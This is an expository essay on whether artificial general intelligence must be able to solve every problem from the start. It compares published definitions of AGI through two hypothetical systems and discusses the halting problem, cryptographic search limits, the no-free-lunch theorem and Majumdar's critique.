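# Must a general intelligence be able to solve every problem from the start?

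## What the question asks

General intelligence is the capacity to handle, or learn to handle, a very wide variety of problems, including kinds nobody prepared the system for. Humans are the usual example, since the same person may cook, argue, do mathematics and follow a film. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would be a machine with that capacity. The ambition is as old as the computer, but the name caught on later. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, traces the name to researchers of the late 1990s and early 2000s who thought their field had lost its way. Deep Blue, a chess computer, had beaten Garry Kasparov, and these researchers felt that too many of their colleagues were training machines for single games.

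Narrow AI performs a fixed set of tasks in one domain, sometimes far better than any person. The standard example is the chess program Deep Blue. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, defines AGI in the usual way, as a machine that can perform any intellectual task that a human can. The best-known definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described it in 2014 as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The word "virtually" means that even a superintelligence may have gaps.

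Much of the argument about AGI assumes that a general intelligence should already be able to solve any given problem, from making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen to settling a famous conjecture. Critics conclude that a system is not general because it cannot solve a particular problem, and builders who promise a machine that can do everything have accepted the same premise. Eddy Keming Chen, a philosopher at the University of California San Diego, rejects it. In an account that Erika Johnson wrote for the university, he calls it a "common misconception" that AGI must know everything and solve every problem, since no individual human can do that.

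Chen has a stake in the question, having argued with Belkin and colleagues in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) that today's large language models, the programs behind chatbots, already do. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replies in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that success on benchmarks does not by itself entail general intelligence. One can reject Chen's claim about current machines and still agree that general intelligence never required perfection.

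### Two senses of "general"

Much of the inference's appeal comes from an ambiguity in the word "general". *Response to Blake Richards*, an essay replying to the neuroscientist and AI researcher, distinguishes "general" meaning "not specific" from "general" meaning "universal", or without exception. "In general, Boston has nice weather" uses the first sense, so it can be true even if some days are wet. A general proof of a theorem uses the second, since a single exception would show that the theorem is false.

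Richards said in a podcast interview that mathematics rules out AGI if the term means "literally good at anything". That is fair, but he added the necessary qualification that the mathematics concerns all possible tasks, including bizarre ones that nobody wants done, and that humans show a human degree of generality is possible. He ruled out universal competence, the ability to solve every problem in an unrestricted class. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, goes further in Scientific American and denies that general intelligence exists, because no single type of intelligence can do everything. That reason doesn't count against general intelligence if "general" means "not specific". Her better argument is that abilities can conflict. Young children learn fast and flexibly, and for related reasons plan badly, so such conflicts do bear on how wide a range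 one system can cover.

Only the first sense leaves room for more and less. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, an online essay that answers its title with a yes, compares Deep Blue with AlphaGo, the program that conquered the board game Go. Deep Blue could play nothing but chess. A variant of AlphaGo's algorithm broke records in chess as well and did very well at Atari video games. Neither could fetch milk from a shop. AlphaGo's methods were more general than Deep Blue's and much less general than a person, and none of the three is general without exception. (Whether even people deserve the word is the subject of a public dispute between two leading researchers, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis.)

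### Four settings

A claim that a system is general has four parameters. A system is general if it solves every problem in a set P, at a level L, within a budget B, from a time t after launch. L might be the level of a typical adult or of the best expert. B is the time, computing power, data, tools and money available for each attempt. The time t is how long the system has been in use, and perhaps learning, before the claim applies.

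"Every problem from the start" sets P to every problem and t to zero, but does not specify L or B. Someone can therefore shift from arguing that a system cannot solve a problem to arguing that it cannot solve it as well as a specialist, or within a certain time, without anybody noticing.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, arrives at a very similar list by way of mathematics. He writes the claim as AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B), where A is the system, T a family of tasks, μ the probability with which each task turns up, Π a measure of performance and B a budget of computation, memory, samples, time and calls to outside tools. His condition for breadth is

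Pr(Π ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

On a task drawn at random according to μ, the system must reach the threshold θ with probability at least 1 − δ. If δ is 0.1, it may fail on one task in ten and still count as broad, so the word "every" in the claim can be loosened too. A further condition covers learning by requiring the system to reach a threshold after a limited number of updates. Majumdar concludes that "A is AGI" has no definite meaning unless a distribution of tasks is specified. His paper is a single-author preprint, and his full definition includes requirements, such as well-calibrated confidence, that many people would not include in the word "general". A definition without those requirements would still need to specify the tasks and the budget.

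Each setting can change while the others stay fixed. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) finds four scopes for the range in existing definitions: anything, anything important, anything humans can do, and anything important that humans can do. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria, makes a finer distinction, with one grade for systems that operate across most domains of human cognitive work and a higher grade for systems that cover all of them. Narrowing the range from "anything" to "most human cognitive work" changes P a great deal but does not specify L, B or t.

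Whether humans pass at chess depends on the required level of performance, L. No human can learn to match the best programs, at least within the time limits of a game, but a great many people can play as well as a decent club player.

Whether an intelligence can solve a problem depends partly on its budget of time and resources. *Response to Blake Richards* asks whether the young John von Neumann, one of the great mathematicians of the last century, could build a first-rate system for predicting how proteins fold if he had the whole scientific literature, a cluster of computers and thirty years. The essay's answer is "maybe". If he had only an afternoon, the answer would surely be no, even though he would be just as intelligent.

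Time after launch is easy to confuse with the budget, since both involve waiting. Suppose a system spends a week studying tax law before it answers a question. That week counts toward B. If the system keeps what it learned, the next tax question takes it minutes, and its score is higher at a later t. If it forgets everything overnight, it needs another week for each new tax question, and its score doesn't improve with t.

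### Five kinds of problem

The X in the inference can stand for very different problems, so it helps to sort them by what keeps a solver from finding the answer.

- No procedure solves the whole family. An example is deciding, for any mathematical proposition whatever, whether it is provable. Turing showed in 1936 that there can be no general method for this, although mathematicians prove particular propositions all the time.
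- A procedure exists, but it costs too much. Anyone can describe how to find a 128-bit encryption key by trying every possibility. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 of them, and a machine that tried 10^18 a second would need some ten trillion years to get through the list.
- The problem is open: the question is well posed and nobody has yet answered it. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are spaced, is one of these.
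- People have solved it, but a newcomer needs study. Passing an examination in calculus belongs here.
- The problem is routine, at least for an ordinary adult. Fetching milk from a shop will do as an example.

The inference treats failure on any of the five as the same evidence. No system can decide provability in general, so failing at it doesn't distinguish general systems from others. Failure to search all the keys reflects limited time and computing power. Every mathematician who has tried to settle the Riemann hypothesis has failed, so if that failure disqualifies a machine, it disqualifies them too. Students who pass calculus also start out unable to do it, so it makes sense to test a machine again after some teaching.

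Failure on routine problems does count as some evidence against general intelligence. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel hold that a blunder on an apparently obvious task does not on its own show a lack of it, because they expect AI to combine superhuman and subhuman performance in patterns that look odd to people. Which problems are routine also depends on the solver. A small computer can immediately calculate a hundred digits of pi, which humans cannot do in their heads.

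The problems people can solve also change over time. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, remarks in Scientific American that a teenager who passes calculus has done something people a few hundred years ago could not. He does not think the teenager is therefore more intelligent than they were. Knowledge had accumulated in the meantime. A test of generality that uses calculus is therefore partly a test of when the candidate was born and who the candidate's teachers were.

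### Systems A and B

Two imaginary systems are tested on the same 100 tasks, with the same required level of performance and the same budget. System A solves 80 tasks at launch and never solves more. System B solves 40 at launch and 90 after thirty days of learning. Which system is more general?

At t = 0, A solves twice as many problems as B. At t = 30 days, B leads by 90 to 80. If B improves at a steady rate, it draws level with A on day 24. An employer who gave both systems the whole list every day would compare their running totals instead, and there A stays ahead for much longer. After thirty days, A has about 2,400 solutions and B has 1,950. B then gains on A by ten solutions a day and catches up around day 75. These are equally correct answers to different questions about the two systems.

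Both systems fail the demand to solve "every problem", at launch and at any later time. Majumdar proves that, for a finite list of tasks, the average score a system is guaranteed under every possible weighting of the list is its score on its worst task. A is therefore guaranteed only zero, because all the weight could fall on a task it cannot do. The same is true of B, which still fails ten tasks on day 30. Since both systems get zero, as would any person who could not do one of the tasks, this standard cannot be used to tell which system is more general.

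Counting all tasks equally is a choice of weights. By day 30, B must be able to do at least ten of the twenty tasks that A can't do, but it may still fail at as many as ten that A does easily. Whether that is a good exchange depends on which tasks they are. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that there is no non-arbitrary way to sort and weight all possible goals and environments into a single scale. If they are right, a comparison of totals alone, such as 90 against 80, will always rest on an unstated judgement about how much each task matters.

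Suppose A and B now face task 101, which is on nobody's list. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), a paper on the value of general intelligence, describes it as a "meta-capability", a capacity that enhances the ability to acquire other capabilities. On that definition, the scores of 80 and 40 matter less than how each system handles task 101. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* likewise recommends asking how much a system learns rather than how much it knows. Other definitions are based on performance, and some of those favour A, at least on the first day. Goldfeder and colleagues treat this as one of the two main divisions among definitions of AGI, since some require a machine that can do the tasks out of the box and others require one that can learn to do them. We can't choose between these definitions by comparing the scores of A and B.

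### The general-purpose computer

Everybody already calls the computer a general-purpose machine. Turing proved that a single machine, the universal Turing machine, can compute anything that is computable. It reads a description of another machine and does what that machine would do; in modern terms, it runs a program. Without a program, it does nothing useful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, when Turing planned an electronic version in 1946, he foresaw a great deal of work for mathematicians in turning every known process into a table of instructions. A new computer that cannot yet add up a column of figures is still general-purpose because it can be programmed to do that and an enormous range of other tasks.

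*Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, an essay in the magazine Noema, uses the history of computers to distinguish the range of tasks a machine can do from how well it does them. ENIAC, the electronic computer of 1945, was far slower and less reliable than any modern machine, but it was general-purpose because its users could program it for many different jobs. This example shows that a machine can be general well before it is good at any particular task. The essay's claim that today's AI is at the same stage as ENIAC was is much more contentious than the history.

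The comparison fails because a computer does not write its own programs. A program can produce other programs, and Turing expected the machine to take over the purely mechanical part of programming, but somebody has to supply the first program and decide what it is for. People expect more of a general intelligence. *Response to Blake Richards* suggests that if you ask one to fold proteins and it does not know how, it will download AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. If AlphaFold does not exist, it will start reading textbooks and try to invent it.

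The description of System B leaves out how it became able to do the extra tasks. If B learned them itself, from instruction and its own attempts, the rise from 40 to 90 reflects its own ability to learn. But the scores would be the same if its engineers had spent those thirty days writing a new module for each task. B would then be general only in the way a computer is, in that people can program it to do new tasks.

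## What definitions of general intelligence require

Whether System B's thirty days of learning count in its favour depends on the definition of AGI. Goldfeder and colleagues classify the definitions by whether they concern doing or learning, and by which of four scopes they cover. "Every problem from the start" is the most demanding of the eight combinations, because it requires a system to do anything without first learning how.

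Only one well-known definition comes close to requiring a general intelligence to solve every problem from the start. In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, including every environment that a computer could simulate. But they average a system's results into a single score, so a system can do badly in many environments and still score well overall, and they set no minimum score for general intelligence.

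Neither axis specifies when a system must have its abilities. A definition based on what a system can do applies when somebody claims that the system is AGI, so a machine could fall short of it in January, learn on the job and meet it in June. The machine would have to meet the definition at launch only if somebody wanted to call it AGI then.

### Definitions by what a system can do

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition specifies a range of tasks (paid work) and a level of performance (better than humans), but not a budget or a date by which the system must reach that level. Suppose the 100 tasks for Systems A and B are jobs, and solving one means outperforming the people who do it. System A meets the definition at launch, when it can solve 80, while System B starts at 40 and meets it after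 day 6, when it passes 50.

That calculation counts jobs, but "most" could also refer to wages. If the twenty jobs that A can't do account for 55 per cent of all pay, A never meets the definition, even though it can do four-fifths of the jobs. Goldfeder and colleagues object that nobody could assess such a claim, because the set of tasks keeps growing. OpenAI seems to rely on the definition less than it did. According to Scientific American, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told an interviewer in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes a newer set of principles with less emphasis on AGI.

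In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a grid instead of a single threshold. As Scientific American describes it, one axis separates narrow systems from general ones, and the other grades performance in six levels, from "No AI" through "Emerging", "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" to "Superhuman". A system counts as emerging AGI if it does at least as well as an unskilled human on a wide range of nonphysical tasks, including learning new skills.

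System A can do 80 tasks but can't learn an 81st, so it fails the definition's clause about learning. B might qualify on its first day if 40 tasks count as a "wide range", but Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks to use or how many. At launch, B needs the ability to learn but not the skills it will have learned by day 30.

Goldfeder and colleagues call this definition unfeasible, arguing that no system with finite resources could perform so well so broadly without adapting. Their objection may hold for the top of the grid, but it can't hold for the bottom, where Morris and colleagues had already placed ChatGPT and Gemini.

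Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, are far more specific. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they break this down with the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists drew up from a century of test results. It gives them ten abilities, worth ten points each:

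- general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics;
- reasoning about unfamiliar problems;
- working memory, the storage of new long-term memories, and their retrieval;
- vision, hearing and speed.

Only a score of 100 counts as AGI. The score excludes motor skills and specialised professional know-how, and the standard is what educated individuals can commonly do, so a system does not have to match their combined knowledge.

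This definition also includes learning, as the storage of new memories. If System A never improves because it can't retain anything, it loses those ten points and can't score above 90, however much it knew at launch. It must also have the other nine abilities when somebody claims that it is generally intelligent. Requiring full marks is stricter than requiring a system to match a well-educated adult. A deaf mathematician would lose most of the points for hearing, but nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues designed the score for machines, so they could reply that it was never meant to classify people, but then "matches a well-educated adult" describes it only loosely.

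Chen and colleagues, who hold that AGI has arrived, also define it by what a system can do. They start by informally defining AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and they require breadth across several domains and strong performance within them.

### Definitions by what a system can learn

Other researchers regard a long list of abilities as a by-product. Xu (2024), in *What is Meant by AGI?*, starts from the axiom that an intelligent system can learn. He defines AGI as a computer that adapts to an open environment with limited computational resources and satisfies certain further principles, which he leaves open to debate. To adapt, a system must tend to perform better while its surroundings stay fairly stable, and its internal state must change in a consistent direction. An environment is open if nobody has fixed the set of problems in advance and past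 patterns may not hold in the future.

Xu takes most of his definition of general intelligence from Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, who defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt while knowledge and resources are insufficient. Xu first weakens "insufficient" to "limited", so that ordinary machine learning counts as intelligent. He then argues that limited resources always turn out to be insufficient in an open environment, so his definition of general intelligence ends up equivalent to Wang's definition of intelligence.

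On this account System A isn't intelligent, and wouldn't become so if its engineers built in an 81st task. Xu treats a calculator the same way. He also addresses who deserves the credit for B's improvement. If programmers supply each solution, the machine only carries it out. He thinks people so often stop calling a feat intelligent once a machine has managed it because they look inside and find that the developers solved the problem. He similarly objects that the quickest way to a high grade on the DeepMind grid might be to build a separate solution for every problem and combine them. The clause about learning new skills answers part of that objection, since a bundle of fixed solutions wouldn't satisfy it.

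Xu's axiom implies that a person who could no longer retain anything new would be unintelligent, even if they could argue, calculate and plan as well as before. It seems more natural to say that such a person is missing one important part of their intelligence. In a comment under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, David Duffy compares language models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and denies that such deficits rule out general intelligence. Most real patients still learn some things, so they aren't a clean counterexample to the axiom.

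A related definition, familiar in writing on AI alignment, comes from comparing species. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, while humans can learn to build both, as well as space probes, which they have no instinct to build. An AGI would likewise be able to learn a huge variety of domains, including ones it knew nothing about when it started running. This definition also doesn't require human-level ability, because a mind could be weaker than ours overall and still learn across a far wider range than a chimpanzee can.

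*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* (Thomas, 2025) builds on the work of the physicist David Deutsch, who follows Karl Popper in holding that knowledge grows through conjecture and criticism. Thomas defines an AGI as a non-biological system that can create and improve explanatory knowledge without limit. Explanatory knowledge accounts for what people observe by proposing mechanisms they can't observe, and it supports reasoning about what would happen if something were different. On this view, intelligence is how efficiently a system creates such knowledge, and competence is its ability to use it. A system can therefore be very competent but hardly intelligent, as Thomas thinks many current AI systems are.

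Thomas argues that a definition of AGI shouldn't depend on the tasks people do today, since prehistoric humans surely had general intelligence. Prehistoric people would do badly on Hendrycks and colleagues' list, which includes a sample question about the Congress of Vienna. On Thomas's account, that would show a lack of competence rather than a lack of general intelligence.

The phrase "without limit" in Thomas's definition does not imply universal competence, because a process can go on forever without covering everything. For example, a program that lists the even numbers can run forever without listing seven. Thomas does claim, however, that any two AGIs could in principle recreate each other's explanations, though not equally fast or reliably. Nobody can observe an unlimited capacity in a limited trial, and he accepts that no test of it could be definitive.

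Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace the term AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as the goal. Such a system can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they can't. This covers a wider range than OpenAI's "most" work and requires much more skill than an unskilled human has. They still think it is feasible, because the system need not have all these skills at once. They would measure it by how fast it acquires new ones. System B learned 50 tasks in thirty days, or about one every fourteen hours.

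Goldfeder and colleagues claim that only definitions based on learning have an obvious metric, while the others need an endless set of benchmarks. Hendrycks and colleagues' list of ten abilities is a counterexample, because it is finite and people can test it. How fast a system learns also depends on which tasks it has to learn, and Goldfeder and colleagues don't define "useful".

### The definitions applied to Systems A and B

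The table is based on the assumptions that the 100 tasks are all the tasks each definition covers, that they count equally, and that B does its own learning.

| Definition | What the system must be able to do | System A (80 throughout) | System B (40, then 90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Charter | Outperform humans at most paid work | Yes, from launch | Yes, after day 6 |
| Morris and colleagues, emerging level | A wide range of nonphysical tasks, including learning | No, it can't learn | Perhaps from launch, if 40 tasks are a wide range |
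| Hendrycks and colleagues | Everything on a list of ten abilities | No | No, 90 is not 100 |
| Chen and colleagues | Almost all cognitive tasks a human can do | Arguably, from launch | Arguably, from about day 24 |
| Wang, Xu | Adapt to an open environment | No | Yes, if it also adapts to tasks off the list |
| Comparison of species | Learn a huge variety of unforeseen domains | No | Only if its builders didn't prepare it for the new tasks and it can go much further |
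| Thomas, after Deutsch | Create explanations without limit | No | The scores can't settle it |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | Learn to exceed humans at any human task, and learn useful tasks beyond those | No | Not shown, with ten tasks still unsolved |

None of the eight definitions requires a machine to solve every problem, at launch or later. Under the first four, a machine counts as AGI at launch only if it is already competent over a bounded range. The other four require competence at launch only in learning or in creating explanations. The strictest definition, from Hendrycks and colleagues, requires every item on a written list, but the list includes nothing beyond what an educated adult can do.

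Goldfeder and colleagues dismiss four of the seven definitions in their table as inconsistent, arguing that a definition limited to human or valuable tasks isn't truly general. (One of the four is OpenAI's definition, which they mistakenly credit to Morris and colleagues and then list again under OpenAI.) That objection holds only if "general" means "without exception". If it means "not specific", a general ability can have limits without contradiction.

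### Four things Chen and colleagues do not require

Chen and colleagues argue for the limits directly. Johnson lists four things that, in their view, general intelligence does not need:

- Perfection. Few people have perfect knowledge even of their own speciality, and people misremember and reason badly without losing their claim to intelligence.
- Universality. No individual can do every cognitive task, and other species have abilities that humans lack. An octopus can control each of its eight arms independently.
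- Similarity to humans. The human brain is one cognitive architecture among possible others.
- Superintelligence. A system can be generally intelligent without exceeding human abilities.

Two of these concern the level, one the range, and one how a system gets its results. The argument for all four is based on equal treatment. If a requirement would disqualify every individual human, or a human with an unusual body, it can't be a requirement for general intelligence. This is persuasive if humans have general intelligence, as Chen and colleagues assume. For their separate claim about current language models, they offer increasingly demanding kinds of evidence.

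They also reject other supposed requirements, including speed of learning. A chess master who needed ten years to reach that standard, they write, is as good a player as one who needed a single year. Elisa Freschi, a philosopher commenting at Daily Nous, replies that the gap between an infant and a language model is of another order. She argues that an infant learns a language from so little data that it must be recognising patterns, while the model learns it through the sheer amount of data.

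The chess example implies that if the time taken to reach a standard doesn't matter, System B on day 30 is as capable as a system that had the same 90 abilities at launch. One can accept this and still agree with Freschi.

Definitions also disagree about whether general intelligence requires autonomy. Chen and colleagues compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which they treat as a source of accurate answers that speaks only when asked. Will Conner objects at Daily Nous that general intelligence plausibly includes forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them adaptively, and that the oracle example doesn't address this view. An oracle might meet Chen and colleagues' definition but would fail OpenAI's, which requires "highly autonomous" systems.

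### Replies to Chen and colleagues

The philosopher Edward Feser (2026) rejects their definition in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, arguing that it fails in three ways. It is circular if "cognitive tasks" means tasks that require intelligence. It is too broad, because an imitation of intelligence could satisfy it, much as pyrite satisfies the definition of gold as a yellow metal. And it names things that follow from intelligence, such as mathematics and science, without stating the essence of intelligence. He thinks this essence consists of forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another.

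The charge of circularity is the easiest to answer, because Chen and colleagues name the domains they have in mind (mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative tasks), and a critic can check performance in those without using the word "cognitive". The gold example is a stronger objection. It shows that a definition based on performance can't settle whether a machine thinks or only appears to, so anyone who cares about that question needs a different criterion. But a stricter criterion wouldn't require a machine to be competent from the start. Feser says that immaturity can block the abilities that flow from intelligence, so on his account a child may have the essence of intelligence and still fail all 100 tasks.

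Feser also argues that it isn't enough to say intelligence needn't replicate human cognition, since someone could say the same in defence of calling a stone intelligent. We need some criterion for when a thing is too unlike humans to count. Chen and colleagues have a criterion that excludes the stone, since it can't do any of the tasks, but their criterion is performance, which Feser doesn't accept as proof of intelligence.

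Tim Maudlin, another philosopher, makes a similar objection with an imaginary look-up table that pairs every possible typed input with a suitable reply. A machine that merely consulted the table could handle any task that a person can do through a keyboard, but Maudlin thinks nobody would call it intelligent. The machine would be fully competent at launch and would never learn anything, so if Maudlin is right, competence at launch is not sufficient for intelligence.

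Such a table couldn't exist, because there are about 10^143 possible 100-character messages using 26 letters and a space, and only about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin grants this but answers that the point is conceptual. He is right that the example refutes any definition based only on inputs and outputs. A definition that also limits memory, as Xu's does, excludes the table. Maudlin adds that language models now prove that an unintelligent system can be small and still give mostly good outputs, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the matter in dispute.

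Daniel Story, writing in the same discussion, thinks Chen and colleagues shift their definition of general intelligence. They first define it by the tasks humans can do, but when critics point out that some of those tasks need a body, they call the objection anthropocentric. Story counts motor control among the core cognitive abilities, so he concludes that a disembodied alien might be intelligent without being generally intelligent in their original sense. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid the problem by excluding physical skills in advance. That choice is debatable, but it keeps the range of skills fixed.

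The blog post *Turing cycles* objects to the question itself, arguing that human-level intelligence is a grab bag of related abilities and that the history of intelligence testing shows how easily people mistake it for one thing. On this view, AI already has human-level intelligence in one sense and lacks it in another. This makes a plain verdict hard to defend, and it is even harder to defend requiring a general intelligence to solve every problem. If the abilities are only loosely related, failure at one tells us little about the rest. The objection also complicates definitions based on learning, because learning a language and learning to ride a bicycle may be separate abilities.

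Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher who also commented at Daily Nous, blames the confusion on mixing the kind of intelligence humans have with Turing's concept of a universal computer. He considers humans more general than thermostats or bacteria. But he thinks humans are neither more nor less general than corporations, Wikipedia and some neural networks, because their ranges of abilities are too different. The same could be true of systems A and B on day 30. If B still fails one task that A can do, neither system can do everything the other can.

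### Is the definition now too easy to satisfy?

In the comments on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), one reader calls the definition too broad and another complains that it sets the bar low when convenient. These objections raise the question of whether dropping universality makes a definition too permissive. For the 100 tasks, that depends on the pass mark. At 100, neither A nor B ever passes. At 80, A passes from launch and B from day 24. At 40, both pass from launch. A pocket calculator that can do one task on the list passes only if the mark falls to 1, so any mark from 2 to 99 excludes it without requiring universality.

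Chen and colleagues decline to set a threshold for general intelligence. They hold that any exact threshold would be arbitrary and that clear cases are enough, such as humans, who qualify, and calculators, which don't. That is a sensible way to treat a vague term, but language models aren't a clear case, as the disagreement about them shows.

The phrase "tasks that a human can do" can mean tasks that at least one human can do or tasks that a typical individual can do. Suppose a hundred people each practise one trade and know nothing of the other ninety-nine. Under the first reading, each of them can do only one task in a hundred, so the definition excludes all the people it was supposed to include. Under the second, they all pass easily. Chen and colleagues need the second reading because they compare machines with individual humans, and Hendrycks and colleagues adopt it explicitly.

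One commenter thinks this comparison with humans sets too low a bar for machines. No human has a language model's data, memory or computing power, so the commenter argues that the model should do better, and suggests comparing it with a human given the same energy and space. That would measure efficiency, which is worth knowing, but not range, because a person with a huge library is no less general than a person without one. Some limit on resources is still useful because it rules out look-up tables.

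A system can also get a high total while failing a whole domain. If the 100 tasks were divided equally among the five domains that Chen and colleagues mention, A could score 80 by solving every task in four domains and none in science. One remedy is to require at least half marks in every domain. A would then fail if all its gaps were in one domain. B would pass on day 30 wherever its gaps were, because even with all ten in one domain it would still solve ten of the twenty tasks there. Adding the learning of new skills as a sixth domain would exclude A wherever its gaps were. Neither change would require a system to solve every problem, since it could fail half the tasks in each domain and still pass.

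## What mathematics rules out and what it allows

Mathematicians proved in the 1930s that no machine could solve every problem. Another part of mathematics, the theory of ideal learners, addresses the "from the start" part of the question. It describes how well a machine could do if it began with no knowledge of its surroundings and, in most versions, had unlimited computing power.

### The halting problem

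The halting problem is to tell, for any program and input, whether the program will finish or run forever. It is undecidable, which means no single program gives the right answer in every case.

To prove this, suppose somebody had written such a program, H. We could use it to build another program, D, which reads the text of a program p and runs H to check whether p stops when given its own text as input. If H outputs "stops", D loops forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", D stops. Now give D its own text. If D stops, H must have output "runs forever", and if D runs forever, H must have output "stops". H is wrong either way, so there can't be such a program.

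For each candidate H, the proof constructs a program that H fails on, though a different candidate may handle that program easily. A cautious checker could run any program for a million steps and then answer either "it stops" or "don't know". It would never be wrong, and with a higher step limit it could recognise more of the programs that stop. But no checker can correctly say whether every program stops. The same limit applies to a person who follows a fixed method, although some philosophers have argued from a related theorem of Gödel's that human minds escape it.

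Undecidability in this sense applies only to families of questions. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, has been open since 1742. A short program can check 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop if it finds an exception, so H would settle the conjecture by determining whether that program stops. Two even shorter programs simply print "true" and "false", respectively. One of them answers the question correctly, but we don't know which. Every individual yes/no question has a correct program of this kind. Mathematicians lack a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, and the halting problem doesn't show that they will never find one.

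(Logicians also call a statement undecidable when a given set of axioms neither proves nor refutes it. A single statement can be undecidable in that sense, and for all anyone knows Goldbach's conjecture is.)

### A problem that only one program can solve

A hash function turns a text of any length into a string of fixed length, and cryptographers design secure ones so that nobody can feasibly work back from the output to the text. Suppose you pick 1,000 bits at random, compute their 4,096-bit hash and publish it. The puzzle of finding your 1,000 bits almost certainly has exactly one solution, and anyone can check a proposed solution in a moment. The obvious way to solve it is to try every possibility, as with finding an encryption key, but that would take too much computation.

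There are about 10^301 strings to try. If each of the 10^80 or so atoms in the observable universe tested 10^18 strings a second for thirty billion years, they would get through about 10^116. A quantum computer could cut the search to roughly 10^150 steps, which is still far too many. This assumes that the hash function has no hidden weakness. Cryptographers believe that good hash functions have none, but nobody has proved it.

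A program that does nothing except print the string you picked would solve the puzzle immediately. The program has no intelligence, yet no general intelligence in the physical universe could solve the same puzzle without looking inside the program or tricking you. However intelligent a system is, there will always be some narrow program it can't match at that program's own task, so no system can qualify as general by matching every narrow program.

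### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem is about learning. A tiny version has three inputs, a, b and c, each labelled 0 or 1. That gives eight possible labellings, which we assume are equally likely. A learner sees that a and b are both labelled 1 and must predict the label of c. Two labellings fit what it has seen, and they are still equally likely.

| Prediction for c | Chance of being right if c is 0 | Chance of being right if c is 1 | Average |
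|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 with probability q, otherwise 0 | 1 − q | q | 1/2 |

The no free lunch theorem says that no learning method beats any other when results are averaged over all possible labellings of the inputs. With two possible labels, every method averages one-half accuracy on inputs whose labels it hasn't seen, the same as a coin toss, even if there are a thousand inputs. This is why both Yann LeCun and Blake Richards have cited the theorem against AGI.

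The result depends on treating all labellings as equally likely. Under that assumption, the labels of a and b carry no information about c, so it describes a world in which nobody could learn anything. Suppose instead that the two uniform labellings, 000 and 111, each have a probability of 0.3, and the other six share the remaining 0.4 equally. After two 1s, the probability of a third is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.067), or about 82 per cent, so a learner that continues the pattern does better than one that bets against it, which is right about 18 per cent of the time.

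Weighting all labellings equally also means that almost all of them are noise. Among all the ways to label 1,000 inputs, fewer than one in 10^30 has a description shorter than 900 bits, because there are far fewer short descriptions than labellings. A learner that did well on every labelling with a short description, and no better than chance on the rest, would have an average accuracy indistinguishable from one half, yet it would be very useful in any world with regularities. The theorem does show that learning needs some assumption about which patterns are more likely, and that no assumption suits every possible world.

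### Majumdar's dilemma

According to Majumdar, these limits make the definition of AGI as universal problem solving either impossible to satisfy or empty. If the class of problems is unrestricted, it includes the halting problem, so no program can guarantee success. If somebody narrows the class until success is possible, he argues, the result depends entirely on which class they chose, and "universal problem solver" just means competence in a bounded domain.

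He is right that universal problem solving is impossible for an unrestricted class of problems, and that any achievable claim has to specify its class. Such a claim can still be informative. The universal Turing machine, for example, is universal only with respect to computable functions, and that is a highly informative fact in computer science. Some comparisons also don't need a distribution of tasks. If one system does at least as well as another on every task and better on some, its average is never lower, however we weight the tasks. Few pairs of real systems will be ordered this way, but when they are, we can call one more general without choosing weights.

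Several of Majumdar's further results are weaker than he claims. He holds that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution of tasks can cost a system its generality. His proof adds a task that the system fails and gives it a weight larger than the failure rate the definition tolerates. If the definition tolerates failure on one task in ten, the new task needs more than a tenth of the total weight. A smaller change is enough only for a system that is already close to the limit. (One that fails 9 per cent of the time would need a change of just over 1 per cent.)

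His theorem against universal robustness has a similar gap. He argues that a system isn't robust if some disturbance harms its performance on any share of tasks above zero. But his definition of robustness allows harm to a limited share of tasks. If the limit is 10 per cent and the disturbance harms performance on 5 per cent, the system still counts as robust. The proof works only when the limit is zero.

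Majumdar also gives a limit on transfer, the benefit of earlier tasks for later ones. The average score on n practice tasks differs from the true average, in expectation, by at most √(2I/n), where I measures how much information about those particular tasks the system has retained. A small I makes this gap small, which implies that practice scores are then good evidence of broad ability, but Majumdar concludes that they are poor evidence.

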